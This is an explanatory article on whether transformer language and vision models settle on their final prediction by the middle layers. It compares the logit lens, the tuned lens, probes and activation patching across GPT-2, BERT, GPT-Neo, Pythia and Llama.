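# Do language and vision models reach a near-final prediction midway through the network?

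## Reading a prediction before the last layer

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and only the last layer's result becomes the output. Has the network roughly reached its final prediction by the middle of the stack, and is this as true for image models as for language models?

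Some researchers treat the question as more or less settled for language models. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) starts from the premise that "model predictions stabilize mid-network". This can mean several things, and in practice one can be true when another is false. Which of them a study supports depends on how the researchers read predictions from the middle layers and what they counted as close to the final prediction.

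### What flows through the layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside language models. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each vector has 1,600 numbers. In every layer, an attention step lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step processes each vector separately.

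A layer doesn't overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $l$, and $F_l$ is what that layer adds. $F_l$ also depends on the other tokens, which the formula omits. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the output head, a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary entry. This produces one score, or logit, for each entry (50,257 in GPT-2), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

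The model predicts the next token at every position, not just at the end of the text. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", it predicts what follows "The", what follows "The Colosseum", and so on. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so no prediction can draw on the word it is meant to predict. A text of a thousand tokens therefore gives a thousand predictions, and one may settle at layer 10 while the one next to it is still changing at layer 40.

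*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called an image token. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 image tokens. The model puts one extra vector, the class token (CLS), before the image tokens. This token doesn't represent any part of the image. The layers add their updates as in GPT-2, except that every token can attend to every other token. After the last layer, the output head reads only the class token. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the head has 1,000 rows, one per category, and the network gives one answer per image.

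Language and vision models therefore start with different amounts of information. A language model's hidden state begins as the vector for the current word, which already narrows down the next word considerably. The class token begins as the same learned vector for every picture, so it carries no information about the picture before the first attention step. During training, a language model's head also reads the last state at every position, while a vision transformer's head never reads the image tokens. For this reason, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treated it as an open question whether applying the head to the image tokens would give meaningful results.

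### The logit lens

Since every layer adds to the same running sum, a researcher can simply apply the output head early. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the trick the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W\,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

It helps to put this next to what the model really computes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the true output as a function of the same hidden state. In the notation used here:

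$$\text{Output} = W\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. This amounts to deleting every layer after $l$ and applying the head directly to the intermediate state. Joseph describes the image version the same way in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. For images, the head is usually applied to the class token's intermediate state, as in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

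Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) leave the normalisation out of the formula in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, but report a separate check that their findings hold when it is included.

Why should any of this produce sensible words? It needn't. *interpreting GPT* offers a thought experiment: imagine a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. All the information survives, and the logit lens returns garbage. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't behave like that. Adding updates to a running sum makes it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector alone. And weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. That is a plausible story rather than a proof, and it has an awkward consequence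 for anyone hunting for late predictions: gibberish from the lens at layer 10 doesn't establish that the model has no prediction at layer 10. (The tuned lens, the remedy that Belrose and colleagues propose, first passes the hidden state through a linear map trained to match the final prediction.)

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe resembles the logit lens but measures something different. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) train a new linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to predict the correct labels. They leave the network unchanged and compare the probes to thermometers.

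Unlike the logit lens, a probe has to be trained, and it will pick up any class information that a linear classifier can exploit, whether or not the network's own head could use it. Alain and Bengio showed this by attaching probes to a network with random weights, before any training on handwritten digits. Classification from the raw input gave an error of 8%, and the random layers lowered it to 2%. Since the network was untrained, this improvement is not evidence that it had reached a prediction. A probe that succeeds at layer 6 therefore supports only the claim that class information is present there in a form a linear classifier can use. Vilas and colleagues similarly object that probes on vision transformers do not necessarily find the features that matter for the network's own classification.

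The logit lens is also limited because it only reads a model's intermediate states, without changing them. At the workshop, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers. The last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Reading the layers cannot show whether "steward" influenced that result.

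To test whether a hidden state affects the output, researchers replace, shuffle or remove it during a run and see whether the output changes. The common form of this intervention in language models is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues illustrate with landmarks. They run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and store its hidden states. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which gives "Rome". Finally, they run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one hidden state with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, the layer 20 state at "Tower". The model now answers "Paris", so replacing that state was enough to change the answer in this context.

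The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for that same state. This is only one demonstration, but it shows how a state can push the output towards a word that the lens doesn't rank first.

### Four measures of closeness

If the lens gives a believable distribution at every layer, the next step is to decide which of these distributions count as "near-final". Researchers have mostly used four measures for this.

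The crudest measure is top-choice agreement, the percentage of tokens or images for which the layer's top prediction matches the model's final one. It ignores margins, so a lead of 41% to 40% counts as much as a lead of 90% to 8%.

A second measure is the rank a layer gives to the model's final choice. A word ranked third out of 50,257 at a middle layer is already ahead of nearly all the others, though top-choice agreement counts it as a miss. But ranks depend on the length of the list. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank only the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question, where chance alone gives an average rank of 2.5.

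KL divergence compares whole distributions. *interpreting GPT* measures it from the final distribution to the layer's, and so does *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026), a paper on models that take in both pictures and text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{final}}\,\|\,P_l) = \sum_v P_{\text{final}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{final}}(v)}{P_l(v)}$$

The sum runs over all options $v$. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are equal. Swapping the distributions can change the value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

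The last measure is the saturation layer, the layer from which the top choice no longer changes. Geva and colleagues introduced the idea of a saturation event, and *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it. In the paper's example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the word "toy" becomes the top choice at layer 44 and remains so through the last layer. This measure is stricter than top-choice agreement because it doesn't count earlier layers where the word ranks first but later loses that place. It also can't be determined at layer 44 itself, since only the later layers show whether "toy" stays the top choice.

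An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Take a network with six layers and three options, A, B and C. The lens reads out the following probabilities:

| Layer | A | B | C | Top choice | Rank of A | KL from final (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .40 | .30 | B | 2 (tied) | 0.81 |
| 2 | .35 | .40 | .25 | B | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | .45 | .40 | .15 | A | 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | .40 | .45 | .15 | B | 2 | 0.55 |
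| 5 | .60 | .30 | .10 | A | 1 | 0.23 |
| 6 | .90 | .08 | .02 | A | 1 | 0 |

The final prediction is A. It first becomes the top choice at layer 3, a relative depth of 0.5, so by top-choice agreement the network reaches its answer midway. But B retakes the lead at layer 4, and saturation, when A becomes the top choice for good, comes only at layer 5, a relative depth of 0.83. If the final choice only has to be among the top two, layer 1 is enough. The KL divergence has no natural cut-off, so the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, layer 3 passes but layer 4 fails, and with a threshold of 0.1, only the last layer passes. Even at layer 5, A has a probability of 60%, compared with 90% at the last layer.

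The mean saturation layer can fall where no prediction saturates. For example, if half of a model's predictions saturate at the first layer and half at the last, the mean is in the middle. A smooth average curve may come from a mixture like this, so the spread matters as much as the mean.

### The final prediction and the correct answer

All four measures compare a layer's readout with the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Many studies compare the readout with the correct answer instead. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because good models are usually right, but they can give different results. In *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2's layer-by-layer predictions for what follows "model with 175" went from "million" to a comma, but the text had "billion". By the last layer, the readout had fully converged on the model's answer, which was wrong.

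Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report both how highly a layer ranks the model's final choice and how often the layer's leading option is correct. They tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 questions from each of several sets. On the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, the model's final choice already had an average rank of 1.05 out of 4 at layer 25, and the leading option at that layer was correct for 40% of the questions. On the easier CommonsenseQA, the prediction was about equally settled at that layer, with an average rank of 1.01, but accuracy was 87%.

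Vision studies often measure predictions against the correct class. Vilas and colleagues' class identifiability score measures how highly the correct class ranks. Gao and colleagues record the first layer at which the correct class ranks first, for images where it does so at some layer. If B is the correct answer in the table above, Gao and colleagues' measure gives layer 1, even though the network's prediction doesn't settle on its final answer, A, until layer 5.

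## GPT-2: a good guess by the middle layers

The idea that a language model has roughly reached its prediction midway through the network goes back to *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens. The post runs the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and reads out the layers at twenty consecutive positions. It reports that GPT-2 has a "pretty good guess" at the next token at some point in the middle, and that the later layers refine this guess.

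### Three plots of one abstract

The first plot shows the top guess at every second layer. The guesses for a position tend to start as nonsense, turn into words of the right grammatical type or register, and then improve, though some positions skip a phase. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive". The abstract's next word is "autoregressive", but either guess would also make sense. After "aut", the first piece of "autoregressive", later layers replace the early guess "oreceptor" with the correct "oregressive".

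The second plot shows how highly each layer ranks the model's final prediction. In most cases, the middle layers have already narrowed the candidates drastically, even when the top ones are in the wrong order and their probabilities are inaccurate. So "near-final" in this post means that the final prediction is among the top candidates, though not necessarily first.

The third plot shows the KL divergence from the final distribution. It drops abruptly after the first layer and then declines fairly smoothly.

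All this evidence comes from the abstract and a few short test texts shown in the post, plus some more examples in an accompanying notebook. The post doesn't average over a large body of text or count how often the final choice reaches the top ten by layer 24. In 2021 the author published a second notebook that covers models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and includes a modified readout, which made some of them much easier to interpret. The plain lens evidently worked less well on those models, and it fails on GPT-Neo.

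### The vanishing input token

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and as its output head, so applying the lens before the first layer returns more or less the input token. After a single layer, the input token had dropped out of the top guesses, and the readout was already closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift, with early layers resembling the input and late layers resembling the output.

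The post concludes from this that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", a claim it labels as speculative. On this view, the model converts each token into a guess about the next one almost at once and uses the remaining layers to improve that guess. The rationale is that each position has only 48 layers in which to get from the current token to the next, and every layer that preserves the current token leaves one fewer for the conversion.

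A commenter called Gurkenglas then pointed out a flaw in the plots, and the author added a correction. KL divergence is not a distance, so the plots don't show the readout taking one big leap and then small steps along a path. The measure becomes enormous whenever a layer gives almost no probability to the words that are most probable in the final output. The readout before the first layer does this because it puts nearly all its probability on the input token. The colour scale of the plot stops at 30. If the unit is the nat, a layer reaches that value when it gives a probability of one in ten trillion to a word that has probability 1 in the final output, and the true values were much higher. A large part of the drop therefore reflects how extreme the starting point was.

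The correction came with new plots, measured from the input. They still show a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token drops from the top of the list but often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. How well it is preserved varies a lot, even among three commas in the same passage. The author guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. But "G" and "PT", the two pieces of "GPT", should then have been preserved better than they were.

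### Residual connections and weight decay

*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why the output head can decode layers it was not trained on. One of them, the running sum, explains why the layers share a format. If most layers leave most of the vector unchanged, a direction that represents "Paris" near the end will tend to represent "Paris" in earlier layers too, unless training favors a change.

Weight decay, the other reason, accounts for the gradual change in the readout. It penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the vector has to change by a total amount $a$, and that the size of a layer's update is proportional to the size of its weights. A single layer that makes the whole change incurs a penalty of $a^2$. If $n$ layers share the change equally, the total penalty is

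$$n\left(\frac{a}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2}{n}$$

With 48 layers, that is one forty-eighth of the penalty, though the sum is an idealised one.

Results from other models complicate both reasons. Some months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*) tried essentially the same method on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words in a sentence. When they gave BERT complete sentences and read out its intermediate layers, they recovered over 80% of the input tokens for most of the BERT models they tried. In one example, layers 8 and 9 returned "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" without a mistake, while the last layer turned "bittersweet" into "sadseet".

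BERT's task explains the contrast with GPT-2. BERT should output the word that belongs at each position, which in a complete sentence is also the input word. A correct readout at layer 3 therefore doesn't show whether BERT has finished processing the input or barely started. The comparison between BERT-base and BERT-large is more useful for assessing nostalgebraist's explanation. The lens recovered far fewer tokens from BERT-large, especially in the early layers, although both models have residual connections and normalisation. Kao and colleagues therefore argue that these features alone can't guarantee that the output head can decode every layer.

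In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds relative to the running sum. These updates stay relatively large through the first half of the network, shrink sharply around the middle and grow again only in the last few layers. Some shrinkage is expected, because the running sum gets longer as updates accumulate, so an update of the same size changes its direction less. Larger weights in the later layers could compensate, but weight decay discourages them.

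Another of their experiments better fits the idea that deeper models spread the work over more layers. They trained linear maps from the hidden states of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a larger, deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to do a similar computation in smaller steps.

Neither reason explains why the input token suddenly disappears from the readouts after the first layer, even though small changes are easier to make. nostalgebraist considered whether the token might still be encoded indirectly, with the state for "plasma" representing the kind of word that usually follows "plasma". The post gives two reasons to doubt this. First, GPT-2's layers don't share weights, so each would have to learn this translation separately. Second, the earliest readouts should then look like naive guesses from a single word, but they are just as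 often oddities like "Garland".

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models built for research. Predictions held up well when the middle layers were changed in either way, but either change at the first layer ruined the predictions. The researchers infer that the first layer is more an extension of the initial lookup that turns tokens into vectors than a normal layer. If so, the jump would be part of the lookup, and the small refinements would start only after it, though this doesn't explain why the lookup needs a whole layer to complete.

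### Plasma and endless repetition

The post also contains two cases in which the middle layers have no good guess. The first is a short text about the word "plasma". One sentence says that when people say plasma, they sometimes mean a state of matter, and the next begins "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks poorly until the very last layers, where it reaches the top. The author found this surprising because "when people say" also appears in the previous sentence, so a simple rule for continuing repetitions would have predicted "plasma".

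To copy "plasma", the model must have stored it somewhere, most likely at the position where the word first occurred. The input token did stay unusually visible through the layers there. "Plasma" may be missing from the readout after the second "say" because attention hadn't yet fetched it. But attention may also have fetched it much earlier, with the hidden state holding it in a form that the output head can't read. The lens output would be the same in both cases.

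In the second case, a passage repeats exactly, over and over, as text generated by GPT-2 often did. The upper half of the network picks up the pattern, but readouts from the lower half show no trace of it even after several repetitions. One would expect this to be among the easiest predictions, so easy continuations evidently don't always emerge early in the network.

Copying of this kind has since become a standard example of late convergence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that in complex copying tasks the readout may stay spread over many tokens until the last few layers. It also describes a simple case where the token to be copied enters a twelve-layer model's top 20 predictions at layer 6 and then rises steadily. The survey offers both as illustrations and gives no measurements for them.

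### Early guesses or early features?

Lad and colleagues tell a rather different story about the first half of the network. They propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do |
|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens that belong to one word or name |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning and context |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token |
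| Residual sharpening | Clear away leftovers and adjust the confidence of the prediction |

The model does little to predict the next token until about halfway through its layers. Before that, it builds up information, some of which may help predict much later tokens. The stages have fuzzy boundaries and describe averages, so individual tokens can differ.

The evidence comes from a million tokens of text and includes results for GPT-2 XL, the same 48-layer model that nostalgebraist used. Under the logit lens, the prediction gets very little closer to the final distribution in the first half of the network. The KL divergence between the two starts its main descent around the midpoint. "Prediction neurons", feed-forward units that raise the scores of particular tokens, also start to appear there. They are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85. In the last few layers, neurons that lower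 the scores of particular tokens outnumber prediction neurons.

The same lens on the same model shows a good guess by the middle layers in one account and hardly any progress by then in the other. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. A token can climb from rank 20,000 to rank 20 while its probability remains tiny, which is a large change in a plot of ranks but barely affects the KL divergence. The samples also differ in size, with twenty positions in one and a million in the other.

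The disagreement over what the early layers do is harder to resolve, because a flat readout doesn't prove that those layers lack a prediction. Resolving it would require showing that they hold useful information other than a guess about the next token, and that the model uses that information.

On the first point, Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect the sense in which a word is used. As their account predicts, accuracy peaks around the middle of the network, while the readout is still very uncertain, and then declines. But the probes are weak. Their accuracy stays below two thirds in every model, compared with one half for guessing.

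The interventions by Csordás and colleagues are better evidence, because they test what the model uses. They made Llama 3.1 70B skip one layer at every position up to a certain point in the text, and measured the effect only on later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers at the very top. For the current token, however, the late layers mattered as much as the early ones.

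This fits poorly with the account in *interpreting GPT*, in which the later layers refine their guesses "in light of one another". If that meant guesses at different positions, disturbing the late layers at one position should affect the positions that follow. In Llama, the late refinement at each position seems to happen largely independently, using information gathered in the first half of the network. The experiments mostly used ten school-level maths problems, recorded the largest effects, and tested Llama 3.1 rather than GPT-2. Still, they favour the four-stage account on the point where the two accounts differ most.

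Work on Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggests that even readable words in the middle layers needn't be guesses about the next token. The researchers used a variant of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens, which *Silent Dissent* (2026) sets beside the original. In the notation used here:

$$\text{JLens}(h_l) = W\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l), \qquad J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l}\right]$$

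The matrix $J_l$ describes how a small change to the state at layer $l$ changes the last layer's state, averaged over many texts. Multiplying the intermediate state by $J_l$ converts it into a form that the output head can decode.

The words found this way belong to what Anthropic calls the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes that the J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent, but "France" is not an early version of any of these answers. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities. Fluent speech and the recall of simple facts apparently don't depend on the J-space, so something else must prepare those predictions in the middle layers.

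### The lens on newer models

Early tools for the logit lens mainly supported GPT-2 and the first Llama models. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) introduces a toolkit that adds support for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 and automates the plotting. Its only example is the older Llama-2-7B completing "The capital of France is", so the paper offers little evidence about the newer models. According to Wang, layers 5 to 15 establish the general context and layers 20 to 30 determine the specific word.

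For Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's readout with the final prediction, again on maths problems. Around the middle of the network, the KL divergence starts to fall and the overlap between the layer's top five tokens and the final top five starts to rise sharply. Convergence therefore begins roughly in the middle of this model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies similar measures to Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters and their reasoning-trained versions, but reports that its logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

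Middle-layer predictions also differ between models under the same test. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) examines two models that take spoken input and checks whether a layer's top three tokens include the model's final prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, they do for 40% of the samples, and the share climbs towards 100% from layer 21 onward. In Kimi-Audio, the share is zero until layer 19 and rises sharply at layer 21. A score of zero on such a lenient test might mean that Kimi-Audio forms its prediction late, or that the output head can't decode its earlier layers.

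*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an even later rise. The paper investigates why telling a model not to use a certain word can backfire, and tracks that word's probability through a 28-layer model. The probability stays near zero for the first 22 layers, whether or not the model goes on to use the word, and differs between the two cases only in the last six. The model therefore has nothing like the final probability at the halfway point, though it could still have a good guess in nostalgebraist's sense, since the word could rank high at a probability that looks like zero on a plot.

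## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT: when the reading method fails

A late rise in the readout may only mean that the output head can't decode the middle layers. Belrose and colleagues found several language models in which this seems to happen, and developed the tuned lens to deal with it.

### Noise and echoes

The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, has 32 layers. When Belrose and colleagues gave it part of the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, about two thirds of the way through the network.

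The lens even had some help. The researchers used the modified readout from nostalgebraist's 2021 notebook, which keeps the model's last layer and deletes only the layers in between:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_l) = W\,\text{Norm}\big(h_l + F_L(h_l)\big)$$

So each hidden state passed through one real layer before it reached the output head, and the early readouts were still noise.

The lens fails in a different way on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top word in the readout is often the input token. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens gives that token a very high probability at many layers and positions. Judged by the lens alone, nostalgebraist's idea that GPT "thinks in predictive space" doesn't carry over to these models. But these readouts don't show that the models predict late either, because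 they give no information about the next word.

### Four to five bits of bias

Noise and echoes are easy to spot. A readout can also look sensible and be wrong in a systematic way. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives to each vocabulary entry over a large sample of text, and did the same for the final output. They call the lens at layer $l$ unbiased if the two averages agree for every entry $v$:

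$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[P_l(v \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[P_{\text{final}}(v \mid x)\big]$$

The size of the bias is the KL divergence between the two sets of averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers (a bit is about 0.69 nats), with the lens again using the last layer. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure, although one model is 75 times the size of the other. A bias of 4 to 5 bits means that the lens typically understates the probability of the words GPT-Neo favours by a factor of 16 to 32. The typical difference between the two Pythia models is about half a percent.

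A constant error in the logit lens can look like progress from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues apply an argument from probability theory. Rational beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because someone who knew the direction could bet against them and win. If the lens at layer 10 always gives too little probability to certain words, one could profit by betting on those words without looking at the text. Some of the apparent progress between layer 10 and the output is then this error shrinking, rather than each layer updating the prediction with new evidence.

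A readout can have low bias and still be uninformative. For example, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the overall word frequencies would have no bias.

### Deriving the tuned lens

Setting the later layers' updates to zero, as the logit lens does, would be fair if they averaged out to zero over many texts, but nothing in training forces them to. Suppose that the later layers always raise the logit of "the" by 3. The middle layers have no need to supply this boost themselves, so the logit lens will understate the odds of "the" there by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The first correction is therefore to add a constant vector $b_l$, which can stand in for the average of the missing updates:

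$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_l(h_l) = W\,\text{Norm}(h_l + b_l)$$

A constant can't correct for outlier dimensions, which are a few coordinates of the hidden state that vary far more than the rest and tend to be spread unevenly across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and then dominate the statistics of the hidden states. Outlier dimensions can disturb the readout through normalisation. If one entry in a vector of 2,560 numbers is 500 and the others are around 1 or −1, normalisation divides the whole vector by about 10, so the ordinary entries reach the output head at a tenth of their usual size.

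The representation also drifts with depth, even after the outliers are removed. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the hidden states between layers, which measures how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances were. The last layer, which the output head is trained to decode, often differed sharply even from the layers just before it.

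Multiplying the hidden state by a matrix $A_l$ before adding the constant addresses both problems:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W\,\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

A matrix could also undo the arbitrary rotations in the thought experiment from *interpreting GPT*, but it can't recover information that a layer stores nonlinearly.

The last step is to find $A_l$ and $b_l$. The model itself stays frozen, and each layer gets its own pair, chosen to minimise the average KL divergence from the final distribution:

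$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big)\Big]$$

The training target is the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct. Each $A_l$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and is adjusted over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

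### Perplexity, transfer and causal tests

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on 16.4 million tokens per model, mainly by measuring its perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely words. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less from model to model. It also had a much lower bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where it returned sensible words long before layer 21.

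With the tuned lens, perplexity falls from layer to layer, and the readouts tend to converge smoothly on the final distribution. Perplexity measures how well a readout predicts the actual next word, so its steady fall shows that predictions improve with depth, but not that those in the middle layers are near-final.

In Pythia 12B, a map trained on one layer worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, which is evidence against each layer having a format of its own. The loss tended to be greater when the two layers' covariances were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports drift as an explanation for the logit lens's failures. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna directly. The transferred lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general web text, and not significantly different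 on chat conversations.

Two experiments test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. In the first, Belrose and colleagues looked for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed each direction from the model's own hidden state by setting the component along it to its average value, then ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

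The second experiment replaced the values along the ten most influential directions in Pythia 160M with values from an unrelated text, then tested whether the readout and the final output changed in the same way. The two changes agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues also checked the lenses against the order in which a model learns. Questions that a model learns late in training should, on average, need more layers to answer. Using 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B, they found when its answer to each question became fixed during training, and compared this with the question's saturation layer in the finished model. The expected correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of these, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it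 was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about which predictions settle early.

### Does the lens create the convergence it reports?

The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final prediction, so it's not surprising that its readouts converge on that prediction. But the lens may also compute something that the model itself computes only in later layers. Suppose the hidden state at layer 10 encodes only that the text is about the Colosseum, and the model retrieves the city at layer 20. Over millions of training tokens, $A_{10}$ could learn the association and return "Rome" ten layers before the model retrieves it.

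Belrose and colleagues address part of this by training the lens on the model's own output. A probe trained on correct answers can learn things that the model never learned, but training on the model's output doesn't encourage that. In the Colosseum example, however, the model has learned the answer but hasn't retrieved it yet, so the lens can match the final output better by retrieving the answer before the model does.

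The lens is also fairly limited, because it keeps the model's output head and learns only a linear map plus a constant. For a model as wide as the largest GPT-2, that means learning about 2.6 million numbers per layer, compared with 80 million for a new output head. The lens can't do elaborate computation, though that many numbers can still hold a lot of simple associations. The limit doesn't really apply to GPT-Neo, where the tuned lens also keeps the model's last layer, including its attention and feed-forward steps.

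The causal tests rule out a lens that relies on features the model doesn't use, but not the Colosseum case. Removing the direction for "Colosseum" would change the lens's prediction and also stop the later layers from computing "Rome", so the lens would pass the test.

Some evidence for gradual convergence doesn't depend on a trained lens. At each layer of Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer's update to the hidden state with the small change that would most improve the prediction of the actual next word. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly in the helpful direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with an absolute cosine similarity no greater than 0.05, but far stronger than chance would produce in a space with over eight million dimensions. The layers seem to improve the prediction step by step, but this result doesn't show how much of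 the improvement is complete by the middle of the network.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) test the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* because their account of early guesses and later refinements relies on it. Under the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top choices at Pythia-6.9B's first layer are among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. The logit lens mostly returns rare tokens for the same states. The researchers conclude that the model starts with a statistical guess, but the guess could come from the lens. If a hidden state contains little information about the next word, the lens can best reduce its KL divergence by predicting overall word frequencies, and the constant $b_l$ could produce much of that prediction without any information from the model.

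To test for such an effect, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted for only a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top choice in Pythia-6.9B's early layers. They also point out that every layer's map minimises the same kind of loss, yet frequent words dominate only in the early layers. Their experiment makes it unlikely that the heavy weight of "the" in training explains the result. However, it changed the weight of only one word, and a lens that falls back on word frequencies would also do so mainly in the early layers, where the hidden state gives it the least information. One could learn more by giving the lens hidden states from unrelated texts and checking whether it still returns "the" as often.

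Their patching experiment is more convincing, because its result doesn't depend on the lens. They took a hidden state from a run in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the first layer at which the valid options fill the tuned lens's top ranks was a good estimate of where this switch occurs.

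In Llama 3 8B, the lens's estimate came too late because near misses such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter took up some of the top ranks. The objection predicts the opposite error, an estimate that comes too early.

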